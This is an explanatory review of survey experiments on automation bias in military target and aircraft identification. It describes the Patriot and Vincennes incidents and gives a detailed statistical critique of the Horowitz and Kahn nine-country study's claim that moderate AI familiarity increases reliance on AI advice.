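# Survey experiments on automation bias in national security decisions

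## What is automation bias, and how can a survey measure it?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its reliability warrants. Researchers documented it among pilots in flight simulators in the early 1990s and later among doctors who use diagnostic software. Armed forces are particularly interested in it because software now helps them find targets and interpret warnings of attack. Since 2022, researchers have tested for it with survey experiments in which civilians, cadets, soldiers and senior officers identify aircraft, judge strikes or read missile warnings with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI).

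Relying heavily on a machine is not in itself a bias. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, gives an example from the US Navy in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025). F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely. In Kahn's account, the pilots are right to leave the launch to the computer. Their reliance is calibrated, meaning they follow the machine where it is likely to be right and would reject it where it is likely to be wrong.

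Early simulator work illustrates uncalibrated reliance. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, one quarter made the same mistake. Following a wrong recommendation like this is a commission error. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert, as when a pilot on autopilot doesn't correct a drift from the planned altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows it.

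People also err in the other direction, by rejecting an algorithm's advice although the evidence favours following it. This is algorithm aversion, and it often sets in after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, even if it still outperforms them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the two tendencies as distinct rather than as opposite ends of one scale, so someone who is free of automation bias may or may not be averse to algorithms.

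### Two military cases

Writers on military AI often illustrate the two tendencies with a pair of accidents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the US Army's Patriot air defence system, whose crews relied too much on the machine, with the US Navy's Aegis combat system, whose operators relied too much on their own judgement. The contrast is useful, but the official records support it less clearly than the usual retelling suggests.

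On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria were far too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

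Trust was only one of many causes. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it had a poor view of the surrounding air traffic. The battery's crew also followed their rules of engagement.

A Patriot missile later destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This case is even less clear-cut. According to John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air and missile defence, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Nobody had accepted a recommendation to shoot. Hawley (2017), in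 *Patriot Wars*, nevertheless traces both incidents to the Army's naive trust in the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also criticised the largely automatic operating protocol and training that taught operators to trust the software. Such a design suits heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Tornado shootdown is the better example of a commission error, because a Patriot crew acted on a wrong classification that it could have rejected.

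In the second accident, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with about 290 people on board, during a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. The ship's sensor data accurately showed an aircraft in a steady climb, but its Aegis system could not identify the aircraft's type, and the Navy left that decision to people. In their 2024 and 2026 studies, Kahn and her co-authors write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew failed to accept this. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support their account.

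The crew made a series of mistakes. An operator picked up a momentary military transponder signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground at the same airport, linked it to the airliner and reported an F-14 fighter. Another crew member reported that the contact was descending towards the ship, although his own display showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history by the Navy's own historical command, the captain also asked about the contact using a track number that the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet, which was in fact descending.

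The crew believed one another over correct data, but they did not override a correct classification, because Aegis had not made one. This is the reverse of the Patriot error, but it is algorithm aversion only in a loose sense, since the machine gave no advice for them to reject. The incident also involved some excessive faith in technology. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was an airliner but did not pass this on, because he assumed that the Vincennes's more advanced radar gave a better picture than his own.

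### Weak and strong automation bias

The Tornado case may not be an example of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues say an operator shows the bias only if accessible evidence contradicts the machine. Evidence is accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise the contradiction with enough mental effort. Information that workload or poor design puts out of practical reach does not count. The Patriot crew had one minute to decide and a weak link to headquarters, so they may not have had such evidence. In that case, the fault lies more with the people who designed the system, the rules and the training.

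Where the evidence was accessible, the same authors distinguish two forms of the bias:

- **Weak automation bias:** the operator follows the machine without consulting the contrary evidence. The failing is a kind of negligence.
- **Strong automation bias:** the operator knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. The failing is misplaced deference.

They illustrate the weak form with a study of 120 final-year medical students who used simulated prescribing software. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software increased commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. For the strong form, they use an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts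 dropped their own assessment in favour of the AI's. The change made the estimate better 29 times and worse 38 times. Only those 38 cases, about 7% of all estimates, count as bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a system's real performance determines whether trust in it is excessive, however confident users are in their own judgment. They are answering the objection that an expert who is unsure of an estimate acts sensibly in deferring to a good system. In their example, a loan officer hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy, then defers to a scoring system that he knows is poor at assessing people with irregular incomes. His self-doubt does not excuse the decision, because he had good reason to doubt the system more.

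The reply works for the loan officer because he knows about the flaw. It works less well for single mistakes in general, because someone can reasonably follow an adviser that is right 95% of the time and still sometimes be wrong. A wrong decision based on a machine's advice is therefore weak evidence of bias unless we know how reliable the machine was and what the person could have checked. Researchers can control both in an experiment.

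### What an officer decides

The military decision behind most of this research is whether to accept or reject a recommendation from an AI decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and suggests actions to a human. In targeting, such a system combines data from many sensors, detects objects and patterns, and proposes a machine-nominated target, which is a person, object or place to attack. Several armed forces already use such systems in war.

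The officer who approves the strike has to decide whether the software has identified the target correctly, whether the law of armed conflict permits the attack given the likely harm to civilians, and whether to go ahead. Automation bias does the most damage in the first of these decisions, because the other two depend on it. The officer's power to say no, which the Patriot crew also had, is not much of a safeguard if the officer rarely has the time, information or inclination to use it.

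### How a survey experiment works

A survey experiment is a questionnaire in which researchers randomly give participants different versions of a scenario to measure how the differences affect their answers. For example, some participants might read that a recommendation comes from an AI, while others read that the same recommendation comes from a human analyst. With enough participants, the two groups will be much alike in age, self-confidence, attitudes to technology and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the description of the adviser caused the difference.

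To observe reliance directly, researchers can also record each judgement twice. In the aircraft-identification task that Kahn and Michael Horowitz devised for a nine-country study, and that Kahn and colleagues later gave to military cadets, each trial has three steps:

1. The participant looks at an aircraft and decides whether it is friendly or hostile.
2. A decision aid, which the researchers describe as either an AI or a human analyst, gives its own identification.
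3. The participant confirms the first answer or changes it.

The switching rate is the share of trials in which participants change their answer. It measures how much advice influences people, but not whether they were right to switch. Researchers can judge that too, because they randomly choose the trials in which the advice is wrong.

The informative trials are those in which the advice contradicts the first answer. Since the aircraft is either friendly or hostile, one of the two must be right. Correct advice means that the participant's first answer was wrong, and wrong advice means that it was right. That leaves four possible outcomes:

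| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant follows the advice** | Correct use | Automation bias (a commission error) |
| **Participant keeps the first answer** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

An example shows why the switching rate is not enough. Suppose two groups each complete 100 trials in which the advice contradicts the first answer, and the advice is right in 50 and wrong in 50.

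| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 40 | 20 |
| Rejects right advice | 10 | 30 |
| Follows wrong advice | 0 | 20 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 50 | 30 |
| **Switching rate** | **40%** | **40%** |
| **Share of wrong advice followed** | **0%** | **40%** |
| **Final answers correct** | **90%** | **50%** |

Both groups change their answers equally often, so the switching rate alone can't distinguish them. Group A switches only when the advice is right, and improves from 50 correct answers to 90. Group B follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, so it corrects 20 mistakes but makes 20 new ones, leaving its number of correct answers unchanged.

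The four outcomes also have limits. When wrong advice agrees with a wrong first answer, the participant has no reason to switch, so the trial does not measure reliance, even though the advice may have entrenched the mistake. Omission errors do not appear because participants in this task can revise an answer only after receiving advice. Keeping a wrong answer is labeled "algorithm aversion," but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the participant may either distrust the system or simply feel sure of the first answer.

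Dropping a correct answer on wrong advice looks like the strong form of automation bias if the participant could see every feature needed to identify the aircraft. But if the image hid a decisive feature, the first answer was partly a guess, and giving it up may have been sensible. The cadet study therefore counts errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

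### Why some participants get advice from a human

Some people defer to any confident colleague, so even a high rate of following wrong advice does not show that the machine is the cause. If Group B followed 40% of the wrong advice whether it believed the source was an AI or a human analyst, its problem would be ordinary deference, and replacing the AI with a person would not help. If it followed only 15% when it believed the source was human, the AI label would account for the difference of 25 percentage points.

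This effect can be large. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others in which participants had to decide whether to cooperate with another player. Among those who had judged the other player very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when given AI-labeled advice to do so. The label "expert" had no significant effect.

The comparison is fair only if participants have equal reason to trust both advisers. People often expect a machine to outperform a person before seeing either perform, so the aircraft experiments describe the AI and the analyst in the same terms, either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. Even then, the comparison measures only how much the AI label adds to participants' reliance on the advice. It doesn't detect overreliance on the AI in participants who follow bad advice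 from both sources equally often. An officer with that habit could approve the wrong target whether an AI or an analyst had nominated it.

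## What did the nine-country aircraft-identification experiment find?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, designed the aircraft task to find out which people rely on AI advice and under what conditions. They ran it in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a preprint (Horowitz and Kahn 2023), describes the design and results. The final article appeared under the same title in *International Studies Quarterly* (Horowitz and Kahn 2024), and its abstract reports the same sample and main findings as the preprint.

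The experiment's main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after AI advice more often than people with very little background or a lot. The effect is modest. The predicted rate of switching rises from 20% to 25% as background increases, then falls to 16%. The fall is less certain than the rise because few participants knew much about AI.

### Who took part

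Earlier experiments on automation bias tended to use small American samples and rarely dealt with military tasks. The nine-country experiment had 9,016 participants, about 1,000 from each country. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey in the United States and Russia, and Delta Poll ran it in Australia, China, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The samples represent the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they represent only adults in cities. Participants were 46 years old on average, and 52% were women. Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults can stand in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft in practice.

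All nine governments had published a national AI strategy, so Horowitz and Kahn expected questions about AI to be relevant to people there. Eight of the countries also ranked in the top 20 of a Stanford University index covering 22 measures, including investment, research output, patents and jobs. Russia ranked lower, but its government had declared that it meant to become a leader in AI. The researchers also wanted a mix of regions, both democracies and autocracies, countries prominent in international security, and places where pollsters could draw a reliable sample.

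None of the nine countries is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Participants with no background in AI therefore lived in countries whose governments were promoting it, and they may react to a machine's advice differently from people who live where the technology is scarce.

### Why Horowitz and Kahn expected a curve

The prediction comes from research on overconfidence. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a superficial grasp of a subject to overrate what they know. Carmen Sanchez and Dunning later described a "beginner's bubble", in which a little learning makes people overconfident until they gain more experience.

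Horowitz and Kahn apply this to AI. They expect people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it and tend to ignore its advice, even when the advice is good. People who know a little would feel that they understand the technology without having learned where it fails, and so follow it too readily. People who know a lot would recognise both when an algorithm is useful and when to check it. They give the example of a language model that attributes a nonexistent article to a real author. A user has to know that this happens to think of looking the article up.

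They expect a similar pattern over the life of a technology, with people overestimating it in the early excitement, trusting it too little after disappointment, and regaining confidence once it matures.

Before collecting the data, they registered their predictions, which makes it harder to fit a theory to the results afterwards. There were four hypotheses:

1. **Background:** people with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI are relatively averse to it, people in the middle over-rely on it, and people with the most rely on it about as much as they should.
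2. **Trust in AI:** the more people trust AI in general, the more they rely on an AI system's recommendation.
3. **Testing of the adviser:** the more testing and training an adviser has reportedly had, the more people rely on its advice, whether it is an AI or a human.
4. **Self-confidence:** the more confident people are that they can do the task themselves, the less any adviser influences them.

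The study distinguishes trust from confidence, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Trust is a person's own decision to rely on someone or something. Confidence comes from norms, test results or institutions that give a person reason to rely on a system they may not understand. In the experiment, trust is a participant's general attitude to AI, while confidence depends on what the participant reads about the adviser's testing.

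The background hypothesis predicts a hump-shaped curve but not the height of the peak or the score at which it occurs, so quite different curves would be consistent with it.

### What participants did

Participants could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They first practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and no part of the image hidden, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

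Participants then completed ten test rounds, five easier ones followed by five harder ones. They had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, with some of its features partly or entirely hidden. In the easier rounds, a careful participant could still see enough to work out the answer. In the harder rounds, as Kahn and colleagues explain in their later study of cadets, one of the three features could be missing, which made it impossible to verify the answer by eye.

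After the participant's first answer, a "team member" gave a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues reproduce one such screen, in which a human analyst has identified the aircraft as friendly. The participant reads that the analyst is still being tested and trained for these conditions, sees a reminder that they also chose "friendly", and is asked for a final answer.

The software randomly chose whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing", and whether its advice was right. This produced eight advice conditions. In the ninth condition, a control without advice, participants read that their team could not reach them and their first answer stood. About one round in nine was a control round, which is consistent with all nine conditions being equally likely. If they were, about half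 of the advice was wrong, and advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than those described as still undergoing testing.

Participants in the control rounds had no chance to revise their answers, so the experiment did not measure how often people would have changed their minds without advice. Some of the switching in the other rounds may have had nothing to do with the adviser.

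### How the AI background index works

After the test rounds, participants answered questions about AI. Horowitz and Kahn turned the answers into three scores from 0 to 1 and combined them into an AI background index. Kahn and colleagues print the cadet version of the questions.

**Knowledge** is the score on two quiz questions. In one, participants tick every correct statement about AI, such as that machine learning is a type of AI. In the other, they identify the types of AI, and the correct answer is supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning.

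**Familiarity** measures exposure to AI. The options range from never having heard of it, through hearing about it in the news or from friends and following AI news closely, to formal education, work experience or extensive research in the field.

**Experience** combines programming experience with the use of everyday applications. Participants said whether they had used applications such as translation software, voice assistants, film recommendations, search engines and self-driving cars, and whether they thought each one used AI. Someone who used a search engine every day would therefore score lower if they didn't think of it as AI. The listed application closest to today's AI assistants is a chatbot that offers advice or customer support.

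The index weights the three scores as follows:

Background = (1/5 × knowledge) + (2/5 × familiarity) + (2/5 × experience)

A hypothetical participant who scores 0.5 for knowledge, 0.25 for familiarity and 0.4 for experience would have an index of (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.25) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.36. Knowledge has the smallest weight because the quiz was too hard. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions completely correctly.

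A score of 0.36 would put this person well above most of the sample. The median was about 0.20, the mean was about 0.22, and three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The highest reported score was 0.86. A "moderate" background in this study therefore means roughly the level of an average member of the public in 2022, which is far below the middle of the scale.

### How often people changed their answers

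Participants changed their answer in 23% of the 80,158 rounds in which they received advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they had no obvious reason to switch. If a random half of the advice was wrong, the adviser disagreed with the participant in about half of the rounds. If nearly all the switches happened in those rounds, participants switched in up to 46% of them.

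One regression in the preprint, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, seems to show that participants switched their answers more often when the advice came from an AI, by 4.5 percentage points. However, the regression covers all 90,160 rounds, including the roughly 10,000 control rounds in which nobody could switch, and it seems to count those as rounds in which participants chose to keep their answer.

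That alone could produce the result. Suppose people switched in 23% of rounds with either kind of adviser. Adding 10,002 control rounds with no switching to the 40,255 rounds with human advice would lower the combined average to about 18%. The AI would then appear to have an advantage of more than four points, even though the two advisers were equally persuasive. The estimate is therefore poor evidence that people prefer advice from a machine.

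The results are more mixed when the four kinds of adviser are compared directly. Participants followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people hold humans and machines to different standards. People may trust human experts most, but prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a trainee, whom they expect to make mistakes. This is a guess, because the survey did not ask participants for their reasons.

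The reversal is also likely to be small, because a description of extensive testing helps human analysts and AI about equally in the paper's regressions, by 1.6 points for humans and 1.7 for AI. A large reversal would require it to help human analysts much more than it helps AI.

### The curve

The test of the background hypothesis used only rounds with AI advice. In a first plot of the average switching rate against the background index, the rate rises steadily from the lowest scores, peaks near the average participant's score, then falls and levels out above about 0.31.

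They then fitted a model that also takes account of age, gender, education, political ideology, attitudes to AI, practice score, difficulty, the adviser's described testing and the participant's country. It includes the square of the background score, which allows the estimated effect to change direction. If B is the background index, then:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289B − 1.547B²

(The odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. Using their logarithm keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.) At low scores the positive term dominates and switching increases. At higher scores the negative term grows faster and pulls switching back down. The authors also fitted a separate curve for each component of the index, and report these predictions:

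| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiarity** | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| **Knowledge** | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| **Experience** | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| **Whole index** | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Familiarity makes the most difference, with a rise in switching of ten percentage points. People at the top of the familiarity scale still switch slightly more than people at the bottom. As knowledge increases, switching rises slightly, then falls by a larger amount at the high end. Only 25 people answered every quiz question correctly, so that end of the knowledge curve depends heavily on the form of the equation.

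The same caution applies to the 16% for the index as a whole. It is the prediction for a score of 1, which no participant reached. The authors' equation, starting from their 20% at a score of 0, also gives predictions for scores that people did have:

| Background index | Position in the sample | Predicted switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest score | 20% |
| 0.20 | Median participant | 23% |
| 0.31 | Three quarters score lower | 24% |
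| 0.42 | Peak of the fitted curve | 25% |
| 0.86 | Highest actual score | 19% |
| 1 | Highest possible score, which nobody reached | 16% |

For most participants, background raised the result by about four points. The most expert participants had results close to those of participants with no background.

The peak is also at a higher score in the fitted model than in the simple plot, at 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, rather than near 0.2. At least three quarters of the sample scored below 0.42. The control variables account for some of this shift, as Horowitz and Kahn note. The equation may account for more, since a squared term produces a symmetrical arch in the log-odds and can't fit a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. The model also uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, apparently because many participants gave no usable answer about their politics or their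 attitude to AI.

Both versions support the claim that switching rises with a little background and then stops rising. In one version, the average person is most inclined to switch, while in the other it is someone who knows considerably more about AI than most people.

Neither version separates good advice from bad, but one result in the appendix does. It covers participants who got fewer than three of the five practice aircraft right, and shows how often their switches on AI advice corrected a mistake rather than creating one. The share of corrections was about half among those with the least AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. This fits the idea that experts use advice more selectively, although the result covers only the weaker performers and leaves out every round in which people kept their first answer.

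### Difficulty, skill and described testing

The preprint's regressions also estimate how other factors affected switching. The table shows the change in percentage points, separately for each kind of adviser.

| | AI advice | Human advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Harder round** | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| **Adviser extensively tested and trained** | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| **Each extra practice round correct** | −1.1 | −0.8 |
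| **Participant is a woman** | +3.5 | +3.4 |
| **Each higher level of education** | +0.7 | +0.5 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about 40,000 rounds in each column, but none is large. The tested-adviser result supports the third hypothesis, but participants changed their answer in fewer than two more rounds per hundred when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Making the rounds harder had about twice that effect.

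Horowitz and Kahn use practice scores to measure self-confidence, because participants had just seen how well they could do the task. Those who got no practice aircraft right later switched their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The strongest performers also paid more attention to how well tested the AI was, following a well-tested AI about 20% of the time and one still in testing about 16% of the time. The weakest performers followed both at about the same rate.

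Well-tested human analysts were the exception, as participants switched on their advice about 24% of the time regardless of their own practice score. The participants who were best at the task therefore showed the clearest preference for a well-tested human over a well-tested AI.

Those people were a small minority, however. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given them 2.5. The scores also varied about as much as they would from guessing (a standard deviation of 1.21, against 1.12). Most participants could hardly do the task even with unlimited time and a clear view, and some of the high scorers were probably lucky.

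This makes the practice score a weaker measure of self-confidence, which the survey did not ask about directly. It also affects how to interpret the 23%, because many participants' first answers were not much better than guesses, so they had little reason to defend them.

### Trust in AI

The authors' summary makes the evidence on general trust sound clearer than it is. To measure trust, they had participants rate seven statements from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The ratings gave each participant a score from 0 to 28, and the average was about 16.

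Opinions of AI were mixed but generally favourable. Across the whole sample, 73% agreed that AI has many beneficial applications, 62% found it exciting and 53% were interested in using it in daily life. But 43% called it dangerous, 39% thought that organisations use it unethically and 36% found it sinister. Some 46% agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, which gives them a reason to follow its advice whether or not they like it.

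Participants with the least trust switched least often on AI advice, and the rate changed unevenly as trust increased. Those with above-average trust followed the AI substantially more when it had finished testing, while completed testing made little difference to those with below-average trust. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people must first accept the technology before evidence about a particular system can influence them. That reading is plausible, and it matters for any armed force that hopes to earn its operators' confidence by publishing test results, because the most sceptical operators may ignore them.

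The second hypothesis, that more trust in AI leads to more reliance on it, has the weakest support of the four. The paper concludes that it is correct, but the regressions do not support that conclusion. In all four models of AI advice, the estimated effect of favourable sentiment is negative, and it is significant at the 5% level in only one. If higher values of this measure mean more positive views, as its name suggests, people who thought better of AI were, if anything, slightly less likely to switch than others with the same background. Background and trust may be correlated in this sample, in which case some of the apparent effect of trust in the simple plot may be an effect of background.

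### Differences between countries

Horowitz and Kahn do not report switching rates or separate curves for individual countries, such as China, Sweden or the United States. Their regressions include a term for every country except the United States, which is the baseline. These terms remove differences between countries in average switching, so the curve can't be a side effect of, say, one country having both average AI knowledge and unusually compliant participants.

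The models still estimate a single effect of background for all countries, so a strong curve in some countries and none in others could produce the same overall result. The sampling is another complication, because the Russian and Chinese participants all live in cities, where people may have more contact with AI than the rest of the population.

Even with country terms included, the regressions explain only about 1.5% of the variation in switching, which puts a rough limit on how far the national averages could differ. Very large gaps would have produced a higher figure, but the averages could still differ by several percentage points, which would be as large as the effect of AI background.

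## Is the peak at moderate familiarity with AI evidence of automation bias?

The peak is weak evidence at best, because Horowitz and Kahn's curve counts every change of answer after AI advice, including changes that corrected a mistake. In a later study of cadets, Kahn and colleagues call the analysis of switching "agnostic" about accuracy and also count how often cadets followed wrong advice. AI background had no detectable effect on that count, but their model allowed only for a straight-line effect and could have missed a peak.

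### More switching without more mistakes

The appendix result on accuracy suggests that errors may not peak at moderate familiarity with AI. Among the weaker performers, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

Indiscriminate switching would lead to the right answer half the time. Someone who guesses the aircraft's identity is wrong half the time, so when an adviser who is right half the time disagrees with the guess, the adviser has an even chance of being right. For 70% of switches to be correct, the person would have to follow right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice (0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.3).

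Combining these shares with the fitted switching rates gives a rough idea of what could make up the curve. The 60% in the middle row is an assumption, the midpoint of the two reported figures.

| Background index | Switches per 100 rounds | Share that correct a mistake | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.42 (fitted peak) | 25 | 60% | 15 | 10 |
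| 0.86 (highest score) | 19 | 70% | 13 | 6 |

On these numbers, people at the peak make no more new mistakes than people with no background in AI, so all of their extra switching is useful. But if the share of corrections stayed at 50% up to the peak, new mistakes would rise from 10 to 12.5, and the curve would show some automation bias. The illustration also applies the weaker performers' accuracy to everyone, so it can't show which is true.

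Horowitz and Kahn know whether the advice was right in every round. To help test whether the peak reflects automation bias, they could plot how often participants abandoned a correct answer in the easier rounds against their AI background, but the preprint does not include that plot.

The same problem affects the low end of the curve, which they interpret as mild algorithm aversion. About half of the advice was wrong, so people who ignored more of it were often right to do so.

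The preprint also doesn't include the same curve for the rounds with advice from a human analyst. If people with a moderate background in AI also switched most after human advice, the peak would have much more to do with how easily they are persuaded in general than with AI.

### How a squared term makes a curve

In Horowitz and Kahn's fitted equation, the effect of a little more background (B) depends on how much a person already has:

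slope = 1.289 − (2 × 1.547 × B)

The slope of the fitted curve falls by the same amount with each step along the scale. It is +1.29 at a score of 0, +0.67 at 0.2, zero at the turning point of about 0.42, and −1.37 at 0.86, the highest observed score. If switching rises steeply among people with low scores and then flattens, the fitted curve has to fall at higher scores, whatever people with those scores did.

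A fitted curve can show a peak that does not exist. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed a survey of 188 workers and their supervisors which had apparently found that moderate users of AI are the most creative. Some 38% of the workers were at the bottom of the seven-point scale of AI use, with scores from 1 to just under 2, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the bottom group, the downturn among heavy users disappeared, although the heavy users' data had not changed. He also invented data in which creativity always rose with AI use, and found that a steep enough rise at the bottom made the fitted curve turn down at the top.

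The aircraft experiment's sample is similarly lopsided. The reported mean and spread suggest that only about one in ten participants scored above 0.42, so the descending part of the curve describes a small minority.

The simple plot of average switching rates is better evidence of a fall than the fitted model, because it involves no squared term. But the plot does not adjust for age, education or country, and the preprint does not test whether the drop after the peak is larger than chance would produce. The plot also conflicts with the model for scores between 0.2 and 0.42, a range that includes roughly two fifths of participants. There, the plot mostly shows switching falling or level, while the model predicts that it is still rising.

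### What a proper test requires

In an inverted U, the outcome rises with the predictor at low values and falls at high ones. A significant squared term doesn't establish both. For example, the logarithm of a number always increases as the number increases, only more and more slowly, yet a regression with a squared term can wrongly indicate an inverted U.

In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) proposes estimating one straight line for low values and another for high values. The test supports an inverted U only if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down, and both slopes are statistically significant. The lines need not meet, since they only measure the average slope on each side. Dividing the data at the peak of the quadratic curve works badly, so Simonsohn's procedure picks a point that strengthens whichever line has the weaker evidence. The creativity survey clearly failed this test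 (p = 0.81).

The Horowitz and Kahn preprint reports no two-lines test or equivalent. Its published coefficients allow a rough, more lenient check, which takes the quadratic equation as given and tests only whether it slopes down reliably at the highest observed score. The result depends on the correlation between the two coefficients' errors, which the preprint does not state. On the most favourable assumption about that correlation, the slope of −1.37 is 2.1 standard errors below zero, just past the usual threshold of about two. Any other assumption gives a weaker result.

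Horowitz and Kahn predicted a peak in advance, which counts in their favour, but this doesn't fix the test, because a quadratic regression could give the same result for a plateau as for a peak.

### Is it a Dunning-Kruger effect?

Horowitz and Kahn describe their result as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect. Measuring that effect requires comparing how well each person thinks they did with how well they actually did. Participants never estimated how well they understood AI, so the experiment did not measure overconfidence, the proposed explanation for the curve.

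The shape of the curve also fits poorly with Kruger and Dunning's original account, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. That would put the peak at the bottom of the scale. A hump looks more like the "beginner's bubble" that Sanchez and Dunning described in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018). In four of their six studies, people learned an unfamiliar task by trial and error, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They were not overconfident at first but became so after a few attempts. Their confidence then levelled off before rising again. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at a single moment, so they could not see whether anyone passed through such a bubble. Their curve also falls at the end, whereas the learners' confidence rose.

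The effect of overconfidence also depends on what people are overconfident about. Those who overrate their understanding of AI may follow it too readily, while those who overrate their own ability to identify aircraft would presumably ignore it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence relied on AI too little.

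Psychologists also disagree about whether the Dunning-Kruger effect reflects anything about the minds of unskilled people. Test scores depend partly on luck. A group selected for low scores will include some unlucky people, who will seem to have overrated themselves even if they estimate their usual ability correctly. The lucky people in the top group will seem too modest. Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala made this argument in a British psychology magazine in 2022.

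In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) replied that the pattern survives when researchers avoid the problem. One team sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses and compared their estimated marks in a new exam with their actual marks. The effect shrank somewhat but remained. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed the test and only three realised it before they saw a video of their performance. Dunning added that poor performers misjudge themselves whatever the cause, and that this has practical consequences. His critics answered in *The Psychologist* that statistical artefacts produce the pattern and that good and poor performers do not differ in self-insight.

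In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza allowed for chance in both people's scores and their predictions, and found that the most able people were the most overconfident. If the same holds for knowledge of AI, experts would be the most overconfident group.

None of this could have created the hump in switching, because no self-assessments went into it. But the dispute means the name supports the curve less than it seems to. "Beginner's bubble" would be a better label, though it too is a hypothesis about why people switched.

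### Does knowing more about AI make people more careful?

Horowitz and Kahn assume that people who know a lot about AI also know when to check it. But in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found that people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. In their study, 246 Americans used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. Participants got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study without AI, but overestimated their scores by four points on average. The Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, disappeared. A second study with 452 people, which paid participants for accurate self-assessment, replicated the findings.

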